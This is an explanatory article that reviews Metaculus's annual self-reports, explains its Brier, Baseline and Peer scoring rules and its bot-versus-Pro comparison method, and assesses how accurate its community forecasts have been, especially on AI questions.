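# Metaculus's year-in-review posts and its record on AI forecasting

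## Which years has Metaculus reviewed, and what did the reviews claim?

Metaculus is a website where people assign probabilities to future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in 2015. Its questions cover elections, epidemics, wars, science and the progress of artificial intelligence. Metaculus asks people for their probabilities directly and combines the answers. It resembles a prediction market, except that a prediction market's forecast is the price at which traders buy and sell shares in an outcome. Metaculus forecasters stake no money, though many tournaments pay cash prizes to the most accurate.

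Two known posts by Metaculus look back on about a year of its own work. The first is a letter on 2022 by Gaia Dempsey, then its chief executive, and the second is *The State of Metaculus*, posted in February 2025. Both deal mainly with growth in the number of forecasters, questions and partners.

### How a question works

Any logged-in user can propose a question. Moderators choose which ones to publish and help edit them, mostly to make the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the answer, hard to dispute. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract. A typical yes-or-no question was "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" The answer was No, because the rate fell below 5% before then. Other questions have a number or a date as the answer, and forecasters spread probability over a range of possible values. People can revise their forecasts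 until the question closes, or withdraw them.

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question, which means ruling on what happened. The exceptions are a few questions that Metaculus thinks especially important, for which it names a person or panel in advance to decide. Under its question-writing rules, Metaculus rejects most proposals that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording didn't cover them. Annulment has been an option since April 2023. Ambiguous and annulled questions aren't scored, so a record of Metaculus's accuracy excludes them.

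Metaculus computes the Community Prediction as a median of individual forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The help page gives a small example that ignores the weighting. On day one Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on day two at 20%, and it falls to the middle value, 60%. Bailey withdraws after day three, leaving 80% and 20%, and it drops to 50%. The Community Prediction moved by 20 points over those five days even though nobody changed their mind. One arrival or departure matters far less when there are hundreds of forecasters, which is one reason to check how many people have forecast on a question. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. By default, it also excludes bots, which are programs that forecast without human help.

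Metaculus also pays some users with strong records, called Pro Forecasters or Pros, to forecast on selected questions, often for a client. They provided monthly reports on respiratory disease to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In July 2026 Metaculus answered a critic who, by its account, had described the selection as taking "whoever ran hottest last quarter". It replied that every Pro had at least 176 resolved questions, and the median Pro more than 900. It also estimated that every current Pro had ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform. The question counts are good evidence against the claim that Pros are chosen for one lucky quarter. The ranking is harder to assess because Metaculus did not explain in its reply how it had made the estimate.

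### A company with a promise to report

Metaculus (2022) announced in September of that year that it had become a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Its charter commits it to fostering the growth and learning of the forecasting community, informing the decisions of people who serve the public good, and widening public access to forecasts. Metaculus promised to report on these commitments every year. None of them requires accurate forecasts, so a report could meet the charter's terms with growth figures alone. In the same announcement, however, Metaculus listed its public track record among the ways it was meeting the commitments.

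Grants were Metaculus's main visible source of money in 2022. By August, it had received $5.6 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to a profile on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The FTX Future Fund gave it another $20,000 that October, three weeks before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The new chief technology officer, who signed as Dan, described Metaculus as "well funded by Open Philanthropy" when recruiting engineers at about that time. Metaculus also offers its Pros for hire, but the 2022 figures don't show how much it has come to rely on clients since.

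### The reviews, year by year

| Year | Metaculus's own review | What else a reader had |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None known | An outside review of the whole forecasting field |
| 2021 | None known | An accuracy score for that year's resolved questions, on the help page |
| 2022 | Gaia Dempsey's letter, January 2023 | The September 2022 announcement |
| 2023 | None known | Separate announcements of features and contests |
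| 2024 | *The State of Metaculus*, February 2025, covering mid-2024 onwards | Reports on the bot tournaments |
| 2025 | None known | Reports on the bot tournaments and other contests |

Metaculus appears to have published no review of 2023, though annual reporting from September 2022 should have produced one. In January 2024, when a review would have been due, Metaculus' *Share Your 2024 Forecasts* (2024) covered contests, medals and election maps. Williams, who reposted Metaculus's announcements on outside forums, posted around the turn of that year about new scores, new leaderboards and multiple-choice questions, with no known retrospective among the posts. The first half of 2024 is also missing from the reviews, because *The State of Metaculus* starts in the middle of the year.

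There is less evidence on whether Metaculus reviewed 2025. Its list of company news for February to October 2025 includes *The State of Metaculus* and an October report on community giving since 2023, but the list ends before a review of the year would have appeared. Metaculus's posts up to May 2026 on FutureEval, its AI forecasting site, don't include a review of 2025, though a company-wide review might well have appeared elsewhere. Metaculus could also have reported on its charter privately, to shareholders or funders.

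For 2020, the nearest substitute for a review by Metaculus was a section of *2020: Forecasting in Review* by Nuño Sempere, who wrote a monthly newsletter on forecasting. He described Metaculus as a platform "with a pretty good track record" and listed its tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in rewards, its contests on the spread of COVID-19 and on vaccines, and a series to help El Paso County in Texas plan its response to the outbreak. He also reported how some forecasts had turned out. In one tournament between infectious disease experts and Metaculus forecasters, the forecasters generally did better. On a question that ran from 2016 to the first day of 2020, Metaculus had given a 36% chance to a major pandemic of natural origin by 2026. One such forecast proves little about accuracy, since a 36% event should happen about a third of the time.

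### The letter on 2022

Metaculus reposted Dempsey's letter on the EA Forum as *Metaculus Year in Review: 2022*. Dempsey reported over 1,000,000 predictions on more than 7,000 questions, and 13 new tournaments with $77,500 in prizes. Dempsey also said that Metaculus had received a $5.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy, recruited more than 30 Pros, doubled its headcount and formed a team for AI forecasting.

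The largest figure, a million predictions, is the least informative about 2022 because it counts every prediction since the site opened. Metaculus had already passed a million by September 2022, when it reported over 6,000 questions. Taken literally, "over 6,000" in September and "more than 7,000" in January allow for anything from one new question to nearly 2,000. To show that 2022 was busier than 2021, Dempsey would have needed to compare the number of predictions made in each year.

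The other figures do belong to the year, and they describe Metaculus's resources. The prize money comes to about $6,000 a tournament. The grant accounts for nearly all of the Open Philanthropy money in the forum's profile. The doubling took place at a small company, which had 25 employees in 2023. The AI team had begun in September, when Metaculus promoted Lawrence Phillips, a machine learning engineer, to AI Forecasting Lead and advertised three posts under him. AI was then one of Metaculus's four focus areas, alongside biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change.

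### *The State of Metaculus*

The second review came two years later, on 4 February 2025, from a staff member who posts as christian. *The State of Metaculus* (christian, 2025) opened by reporting a record week. Over 17,000 people had registered for a forecasting contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, more than ten times the previous year's count. Over 3,000 forecasters had joined the contest Metaculus runs with Scott Alexander, author of the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), "double last year's turnout".

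Much of the rest of the post covered software and partners. During 2024 Metaculus had rewritten its site from scratch and made the code open source. By the time of the post, a third of code contributors came from outside the company, and a dozen organisations had made their own copies of the code. Metaculus was also hosting 40 volunteer-run "communities", most of them unlisted.

The post's coverage of AI went well beyond one new team. It described the bot tournaments, which had begun in the third quarter of 2024 and now offered $30,000 a quarter in prizes, and a workshop at which 30 experts assessed AI's economic effects by 2030. It also covered a series on the world five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and an experimental index of readiness for AGI, which combines forecasts on narrower questions into one number.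 The Bridgewater contest ($25,000), the ACX contest ($10,000) and one quarter of bot tournaments together offered $65,000, not far short of what all 13 new tournaments had offered in 2022.

### Registrations, forecasters and predictions

The two participation figures in the 2025 post measure different things. The 17,000 figure for the Bridgewater contest counts registrations, although christian also called these people "competitors" and "participants". The contest had opened on 3 February, one day before the post, so most of them had had little chance to forecast anything. The tenfold rise from the year before reflects wider eligibility more than growth in the existing community, because Metaculus had only now opened the contest to forecasters worldwide.

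In the ACX figure, a forecaster is someone who has submitted at least one forecast, which makes it a stricter count. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) later gave a similar final count of 2,975, including a few bots. The small shortfall from "over 3,000" has no published explanation. Metaculus may have removed some accounts, or some people may have forecast only on questions that were never scored.

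The claim of "double last year's turnout" is less well supported. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists 2,087 entrants for the 2024 contest in a table of personal results, which makes the rise about 43%. Metaculus may have compared the two contests at the same early stage, or counted differently. The 2025 turnout was a record for the series on Metaculus, but it was slightly lower than in January 2023, when Alexander ran the contest without Metaculus. About 3,300 people entered that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?*.

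A third measure is the number of predictions. One person can forecast on hundreds of questions and revise each forecast many times, so if every revision counts, a few devoted users can add more to the total than thousands of newcomers who sign up and leave. By 2026 the page for Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* listed over 3.2 million predictions and 22,000 questions. That is about 145 predictions per question, compared with roughly 167 when Metaculus passed its first million predictions. On those numbers, the platform has grown mostly by asking more questions, while predictions per question have stayed flat or fallen slightly. The comparison is rough, because Metaculus sometimes groups several related questions on one page and scores each separately, and a change in how it counts them would change the ratio. Metaculus put its resolved questions at just over 11,000 in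 the same year, so perhaps half of all its questions could be used to judge the accuracy of the forecasts by then.

### What the reviews left out

Neither review gives an accuracy score or a calibration figure, which would show how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events. Dempsey claimed successes for the year's forecasts and mentioned a new way of scoring tournaments, but did not count the misses. The closest the 2025 post comes to evidence of quality is a list of users and admirers. The CDC had included aggregate forecasts in its seasonal outlook for the first time, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Matthew Yglesias had cited Metaculus. This is some evidence of the forecasts' reputation, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

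Metaculus published such tests elsewhere. It keeps a public track record, and its help page gives accuracy scores for the questions that resolved in 2021. On the bots, christian told readers to wait for an analysis of how they had compared with the Pros in the last quarter of 2024. Metaculus published that analysis on 19 February 2025, fifteen days after the review.

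## How does Metaculus score a forecast, and what did the scoring changes alter?

The accuracy figures that Metaculus publishes outside its reviews come from scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a probability and an outcome into a number. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. A rule that simply awards them the probability they gave to whatever happened, so that a forecast of 80% earns 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't, rewards exaggeration instead. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Someone who forecasts 17% before every roll averages 0.72 points, while someone who forecasts 5% averages 0.80.

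### Three scores for a yes-or-no question

The Brier, Baseline and Peer scores are all proper. In these formulas, p is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who gave Yes an 80% chance has p = 0.8 if the question resolves Yes and p = 0.2 if it resolves No.

- Brier score = (1 − p)²
- Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)
- Peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p among the other forecasters)

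Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. Higher is better for the other two scores. A forecast of 50% gets a Baseline score of 0, and certainty in the right answer would get 100.

| Forecast | Brier if Yes | Brier if No | Baseline if Yes | Baseline if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | +68 | −132 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | +85 | −232 |
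| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | +99 | −564 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | +99.9 | −897 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and forecasts 80% can expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28 Baseline points. Forecasting 90% instead lowers the expected score to +21, and forecasting 99% lowers it to −34.

In the bottom two rows, a wrong forecast of 99.9% gets almost the same Brier score as a wrong forecast of 99%, but its Baseline score is 332 points lower. Metaculus said it uses logarithms because of this sensitivity to extreme probabilities, since one of its main aims is to forecast rare events with large consequences.

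Baseline scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. If everyone gives 99.9% to the sun rising tomorrow, everyone gains about 100 points, so a platform's average could rise from year to year just because it asked easier questions. Peer scores avoid this, because everyone gets 0 on such a question. But the average Peer score on any question is 0 by definition, so a high score may reflect weak opponents.

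Metaculus accepts forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits binary Peer scores to ±691, or 100 × ln(0.999/0.001). A copy of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* from April 2024 listed the limit as ±996, which was calculated with base-2 logarithms even though the formula on the same page used the natural logarithm. The current copy has the right figure.

### One bot against the Pros

With only two forecasters, the Peer score becomes the head-to-head score, 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened and q is the probability the other side gave. Suppose a bot forecasts 60% and the Pros forecast 80%. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.6/0.8) = −28.8. If it doesn't, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.4/0.2) = +69.3. If 80% is the right probability, the bot loses about 9.2 points a question on average, though it still beats the Pros on the 20% of questions where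 the event doesn't happen. If 60% is right, the bot gains about 10.5 points a question on average.

A confident error lowers a score far more than these ordinary gaps do. In the first bot tournament, in 2024, one question asked whether "Rockstar" by Lisa would win the K-pop prize at the MTV Video Music Awards. The median bot forecast was 62%, but a bot that Metaculus ran on Anthropic's Claude model forecast 1%. The song won, and the bot's Peer score was −383. The other bots' geometric mean must have been about 46%, because 100 × ln(0.01/0.46) is about −383. The bot would have needed to score +10 on about 38 questions to offset this.

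By late September the bot ranked 40th on the bot leaderboard but first in the head-to-head comparison with the Pros, partly because that comparison excluded the K-pop question, which the Pros hadn't forecast.

### Numbers, dates and changing forecasts

On a continuous question, whose answer is a number or date, a forecaster draws a probability curve, and the score depends on the curve's height at the true answer. Metaculus treats the question's range as one unit wide, so a flat curve has a height of 1, or slightly less if the answer may fall outside the range. The Baseline score is 100 × (ln of the forecast curve's height − ln of the flat curve's height) / 2. A curve four times as high as the flat one at the true answer scores about +69. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 by experiment so that continuous and binary questions would have similar average scores, and in November 2023 both averages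 were +13. The scores still aren't interchangeable, because continuous Baseline scores run from −230 to +183, a much narrower range than on binary questions.

A forecast earns no points just for being centred near the answer. Metaculus (2022) gives an example of three forecasters on a question whose answer turned out to be 2. The forecaster whose probability curve centred on 2.4 was the closest but scored worst, because the curve was so narrow that it gave almost no probability to 2.

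Metaculus also averages most scores over the life of a question. For example, a forecaster might join a five-day question on day two at 40%, then move to 70% on day three and 80% on day five. If the answer is Yes, the daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. Averaging rewards people for forecasting early and keeping up with the news. The bot tournaments use spot forecasts instead, so a bot gains nothing by updating later.

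### From points to Peer scores

Until late 2023, the site's main score was Metaculus points. In October 2016, Metaculus changed the points to reward forecasters for being right for as much of a question's life as possible (*New scoring system*, 2016). Previously, people could score well by forecasting only at the end. In their later form, points were the sum of a score against chance and a score for a bet against the other forecasters, and both parts grew with the number of people forecasting on the question. The multipliers for the two parts were 60 and 30 respectively on a question with 30 forecasters, and 90 and 90 on one with 210. The same forecast could therefore earn more on a popular question, and a forecaster's total depended on how many questions they forecast and which ones they chose, as well as on their accuracy.

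Critics objected that the scoring rewarded volume. In 2021, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* set out the complaint that on some questions a forecaster gained points even by being as wrong as possible, so guessing at a thousand questions earned more than an hour's research on one. Anthony Aguirre replied that a small reward for taking part brought in more forecasts, which made the site more useful, and that the best way to farm points was to copy the existing consensus, which didn't change it. His reply is a reasonable defence of the forecasts, but a weaker defence of points as a measure of skill. The reward probably also added to the million predictions that Gaia Dempsey later celebrated.

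In May 2022 Metaculus dropped a 50% bonus for the forecast standing when a question closed, and multiplied points by 1.5 to compensate. Point totals from before and after the change look similar, but the earlier ones give more weight to accuracy at closing.

From April 2021, tournaments had their own scoring system, based on the Relative score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a forecaster's probability to the community median. A program that copied the median would have scored zero on every question, but Metaculus calculated that it would still have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize money. In November 2021, Metaculus began hiding the median at the start of each question. It estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of a question's life would have put even a cleverer copying program in the bottom half.

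In the letter on 2022, Dempsey credited that year's update to tournament scoring with "greater rigor and clarity". In April 2022, Metaculus made the scoring clearer by renaming several terms and switching from base-2 to natural logarithms, which changed no rankings or prizes. If Dempsey meant this update, most of the added rigour had come from the hidden period, introduced five months earlier. Multiplying scores from before the switch by 0.693 makes them fully comparable with later ones.

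The larger change came in November 2023, when Metaculus introduced the Baseline and Peer scores, new leaderboards and medals. Splitting points into two scores made each easier to interpret. Most people had negative Relative scores because the community median is hard to beat. This hurt morale, a problem the Peer score also dealt with.

The Baseline leaderboard adds up scores, so it still favours people who forecast on many questions. The Peer leaderboard uses an average. When the staff first tried ranking by average, the winners were people who had got lucky on fewer than five questions. When they set a minimum of 30 questions, the same problem recurred, with winners who had barely more than 30. They settled on adding scores of 0 to bring anyone with fewer than 40 questions up to 40. Gold medals go to the top 1%, silver to the top 2% and bronze to the top 5%, with separate medals for comments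 and question writing.

One reader pointed out that people could still accumulate Baseline points by copying the Community Prediction. Metaculus agreed and said it would act if copying became a problem.

No formula converts old points into the new scores. But Metaculus had kept the original forecasts, so it could rescore them, and it awarded medals going back to the site's founding. Comparing results from before and after the 2023 change is therefore valid only if both use the new scores.

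Metaculus then changed its tournament scoring in March 2024. In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, staff member Sylvain announced that ranks would depend on the sum of Peer scores, and prizes on the square of that sum. Under the old rules, a single user had sometimes won more than 90% of the prize pool. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain applied the new rule to past tournaments and found that the winner's average share fell from 41% to 21%, while the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%. Squaring still gives the leader a more than proportional share of the prizes. On the bot leaderboard for the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus listed totals of 4,020 and 2,737 for the top two, and prizes of $9,658 and $4,477.

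Tournament totals from before and after this change aren't comparable. The Relative score compared forecasters with the median, which usually scores better than the geometric mean used in Peer scores, so a forecaster's score could go from negative to positive without any improvement in their forecasts. Many tournaments already under way also kept the old rules.

A proper score for each question doesn't guarantee honest forecasts when prizes depend on rank or on the square of a forecaster's total score. Sempere and Lawsen had argued that Metaculus tournaments gave people reasons to distort their probabilities to reach the top places, and to keep information to themselves. (Metaculus credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind Peer scores.) Under the squared rule, someone with a total near zero can gain by exaggerating, because neither a negative total nor a zero wins a prize. Metaculus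 acknowledged this in its FAQ and judged the effect small when a tournament has many independent questions.

### Comparing two track records

In the bot tournaments, bots join late and skip questions, and many questions are correlated. Leaderboards don't solve these problems. In September 2024, Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* proposed a method for comparing any two forecasters. The method starts by discarding every question that only one forecaster answered and computing head-to-head scores on the rest.

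Each question then gets a weight. An independent question gets a weight of 1. When Metaculus asks N logically related questions, such as whether a figure will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each gets a weight of log₂(N+1)/(N+1). Three such questions get 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. Six get about 2.4 in total, and 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship would get about 6. A repeated question gets a weight of ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time and so on.

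The weights depend partly on human judgement. Someone has to decide which questions belong together, and the formula is a rule of thumb. It would give 0.5 instead of 1 for a single question, and it ignores how closely the outcomes are correlated. For questions that were only similar, the staff used their "best judgment". For example, they gave lower weights to questions about Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's favourability ratings on two dates a month apart. About 60% of the questions in that analysis had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

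These choices changed the rankings substantially. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, helped by the lower weight on three questions about geomagnetic storms that it had got badly wrong. Another fell from 18th to 36th despite having forecast on more than 100 questions. Metaculus took these swings as a sign that the rankings were noisy. It had set the weights after some questions had resolved, although it argued in the same post for fixing methods in advance. For the following quarter, it planned to set them when each question opened, which better protects against choosing weights to suit a result.

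A weighted t-test then measures the uncertainty. The standard error is the weighted standard deviation of the head-to-head scores divided by the square root of the total weight. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the weighted average. For instance, if scores have a standard deviation of 70 points, the interval is about ±21 points at a total weight of 47 and about ±14 at a total weight of 100.

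The first-place Claude bot had an interval from −14 to 28, centred on 7. If the Pros had also forecast 62% on the K-pop question, the bot would have lost 413 points on that question alone. Averaged over the total weight of 47 then available, that loss is nearly 9 points a question, enough to wipe out the bot's lead.

Metaculus kept the t-test after checking it against bootstrapping, which draws new random samples from the existing scores to see how much the average varies. The two methods gave mostly similar results, but with very little data the bootstrap intervals were far too narrow. For a bot with a total weight of 5, bootstrapping gave an interval of −4 to 10, while the t-test gave −115 to 130.

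Metaculus uses two further rules to avoid misleading winners. With dozens of bots, a few will beat the Pros by luck, so Metaculus picks its bot team using questions the Pros did not answer, then compares that team with the Pros only once. If a question resolves early, Metaculus also waits until its scheduled date to count it. A question asking whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as Yes, so counting early resolutions immediately would favour anyone who habitually guesses high.

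The method has stayed broadly the same, but the types of question have changed. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Wilson and Bash reported that Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. Metaculus warns that the Pros' lead tends to be larger on these newer types, which may explain part of the change between those years. Its FutureEval leaderboard also sets the zero point for skill scores at the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o model instead of the Pros'.

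The significance tests have also varied. For spring 2026, Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.247, the chance of a Pro lead at least that large if the two teams were equally good. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) used a two-sided test, which counts a lead that large by either team. A two-sided test would have given about 0.49 for spring.

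## How accurate has the Community Prediction been, especially on AI?

Metaculus scores its Community Prediction on a public track-record page, where visitors can filter the results by subject, date and question type. *Less Noise, More Truth*, a Metaculus overview of its accuracy that was online in June 2026, describes the Community Prediction as well calibrated, meaning that events it puts at 70% happen roughly 70% of the time. The overview gives no average scores or question counts. The most detailed known figures with a date are from 2023, and they show good forecasts overall but much weaker ones on AI.

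### The record across all subjects

By default, the track-record page scored only the forecast in place when each question resolved. In 2023, the average Brier score under this setting was 0.092 over 1,710 yes-or-no questions. Scoring forecasts over the whole time each question was open raised the average to 0.126, according to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an outside analysis of data up to 13 March 2023. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* gives Metaculus's reported score as about 0.07 to 0.10, which is consistent with the default setting.

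The higher figure is the fairer summary because forecasts made just before the answer is known are easier and less useful. Some of these late forecasts were still badly wrong. The worst was on whether FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had backed Metaculus, would default.

Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, but that is a weak baseline. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* used a slightly stronger one, which forecast roughly the share of earlier questions in the same category that had resolved Yes. This baseline scored 0.247 across all subjects, against 0.127 for the Community Prediction. On AI questions it scored 0.248, against 0.210. The Community Prediction's error was therefore about half the baseline's overall, but only 15% lower on AI.

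Questions with more forecasters had only slightly better forecasts. Across 1,374 yes-or-no questions in the March 2023 data, the correlation between the number of forecasters and the Brier score, where lower is better, was −0.08. On the 33 AI questions in that sample it was +0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average question already had 88 forecasters, and adding more may do little to improve the median. Popular questions may also be harder, which would hide some of the benefit of a larger crowd.

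### What Metaculus has asked about AI

Metaculus has grouped many of its AI questions into series, including the 2020 tournament on AI progress, a tournament on Chinese AI chips, and the questions behind the 2025 index of readiness for AGI. Many of the questions in these series are about things that can be measured within months, such as the best score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems).

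One benchmark question was about the best result on COCO, a test of detecting objects in images, as of 14 June 2021. Metaculus's combined forecast, drawn from 35 participants, had a median of 57.36, with half of its probability between 57.32 and 57.61, which implied almost no change. About a month after the question closed, researchers published a better method, and the answer was 58.70. The median was only 2% too low, but the forecast had put 97% of its probability below the true answer, badly underestimating the chance of an advance within four months.

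Questions like this can test whether forecasters understand the pace of research or the supply of chips. The AGI readiness index is harder to check because, although its component questions can resolve, no event will show that the index should have been 60 rather than 40. Someone would have to decide how strongly each component indicates readiness, and accurate forecasts of the components wouldn't answer that question.

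### Metaculus's review of its AI forecasts

In the outside analysis from March 2023, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.237 over each question's life in the "Artificial intelligence" category, which the analyst described as close to random. Metaculus (2023) responded that May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, a review by staff members Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred.

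The wider sample covered four categories: the original one, two on AI within computer science and computing, and the series on forecasting AI progress. It included 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, and 88 resolved questions about numbers or dates, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people. Metaculus weighted each forecast by how long it had stood.

Forecasts of numbers and dates were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A forecast curve gives a probability that the result will be below x, for every value of x, and the CRPS averages the Brier scores of those probabilities. Lower scores are better. Unlike the Baseline score, the CRPS gives credit for putting probability close to the result.

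| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 number and date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Naive baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction was a second way of combining the same forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, because averages tend to be too close to 50%. The naive baseline was 50% on every yes-or-no question and spread probability evenly across the possible answers on questions about numbers and dates. The Community Prediction's error was 17% lower than the baseline's on yes-or-no questions and 44% lower on numbers and dates.

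The second result is statistically solid. When Metaculus repeatedly drew new samples from the 88 questions, the Community Prediction did as badly as the flat curve less than 0.1% of the time. But a flat curve is easy to beat, because it gives equal probability to every value in a question's range, however implausible. Comparing the Community Prediction with an extension of the recent trend would have been a much better test, but Metaculus reported no such comparison.

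The yes-or-no result depends heavily on the choice of categories. The track-record page had 46 resolved questions in the original category in 2023. If all 46 were among the 64, the 18 that Metaculus added must have averaged about 0.13, far better than the rest. Including them was reasonable, since they were also about AI, but this small group accounts for most of the difference between 0.237 and 0.207.

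Metaculus also defended the 0.207 by arguing that even a perfect forecaster gets high Brier scores on hard questions. If an event has a 40% chance of happening, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24. In a simulation that assumed the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus concluded that there was too little data to reject perfect calibration, so nobody could call the forecasts "near chance".

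That conclusion doesn't follow, because a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In the original category, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions had resolved Yes. Someone who forecast 36.5% on every question would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.232, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The Community Prediction scored slightly worse, at 0.237, though the comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew the 36.5% in advance. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 in the same category, so the individual forecasts did contain useful information that a plain median failed to capture.

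To check calibration, Metaculus sorted the yes-or-no forecasts into bands and drew a 50% confidence interval for each. About half of the intervals included perfect calibration, as expected for well-calibrated forecasts, but 64 questions are too few to rule out fairly large errors. The clearest fault was in the numerical forecasts. A staff member told a reader that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst. Pushing the forecasts further towards extremes had made this worse, which helps explain why the Metaculus Prediction lost its advantage on numbers and dates.

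The review is more than three years old. It came out six months after the launch of ChatGPT, so most of its questions date from before the recent surge in AI. Metaculus said it planned further analyses of accuracy, but no later comparable count of its resolved AI questions is known.

### Contests and the claims about 2022

Everyone in the prediction contest associated with Astral Codex Ten answers the same questions, so the Community Prediction can be compared directly with individual forecasters. Metaculus reports that it finished in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. That would mean roughly 17 of about 3,300 entrants beat it in the first year and 48 of 2,087 in the second. This is strong evidence that the combined forecast is better than nearly all individual ones, since few people could expect to finish so high two years in a row. It is weaker evidence about AI forecasting,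 because the contests covered many subjects and their questions resolved within about a year.

Metaculus also says that it outperformed real-money prediction markets and the election forecaster FiveThirtyEight in the 2022 US midterms. Those are strong competitors, but results in different races tend to swing together, so one election is closer to a handful of independent tests than to dozens.

Gaia Dempsey's letter on 2022 made bolder claims, crediting forecasters with "accurately predicting the war in Ukraine". The phrase gives neither a probability nor a date. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 after weeks of public warnings from the US government, so a forecast of 80% would have been remarkable in early December but would have added little to the news by 23 February. Testing the claim would require the Community Prediction's values on several dates that winter, and even a very good series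 of forecasts would cover only one event.

The letter's other example was Omicron, the COVID-19 variant that spread worldwide that winter. Metaculus and the University of Virginia wrote a joint paper about it. Judging the Omicron forecasts would require comparing them with epidemiological models, or a simple projection of case numbers, on the same targets. Metaculus did not include Ukraine or Omicron among the successes in *Less Noise, More Truth*.

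### A million forecasts on four platforms

The largest outside study appeared in the journal PNAS in October 2026. A Tel Aviv University team led by Michael Gilead examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос*, 2026). The data covered ten years and twelve subject areas. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026).

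Metaculus can have supplied at most about 1% of the data, since it had just over 11,000 resolved questions in 2026. The overall result would therefore look almost the same without it. However, the abstract describes the pattern as evident across platforms, which gives some support to Metaculus's own claim to be well calibrated. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, described all million forecasts as "prediction-market contracts", a label that doesn't fit Metaculus. The published abstract uses "contracts and questions" instead.

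The exceptions matter more for AI. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated those involving elections. If the technology result holds for AI questions on Metaculus, the site's probabilities for AI milestones may tend to be too high. But technology is a much broader category than AI, and the COCO forecast erred in the opposite direction. Metaculus's 2023 review mentioned an earlier study by the forecaster Charles Dillon of whether its AI forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic, but too few questions had resolved since then for Metaculus to tell whether his conclusions still held.

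### Forecasts of distant AI milestones

Many readers come to Metaculus for its forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Forecasts made years ahead have a much thinner record than those made weeks ahead. These were the Community Prediction's average Brier scores on the track-record page in 2023, with the number of questions in brackets:

| Time before resolution | All subjects | "Artificial intelligence" category |
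|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | none |

The Community Prediction's AI forecasts did slightly worse a year ahead than a constant 50% would have. Thirteen questions are too few to establish that the forecasts were useless, and the Metaculus Prediction scored a respectable 0.107 a year ahead. The table has only one AI question at three years and none at five, so it contains almost no evidence about how accurate long-range AI forecasts are.

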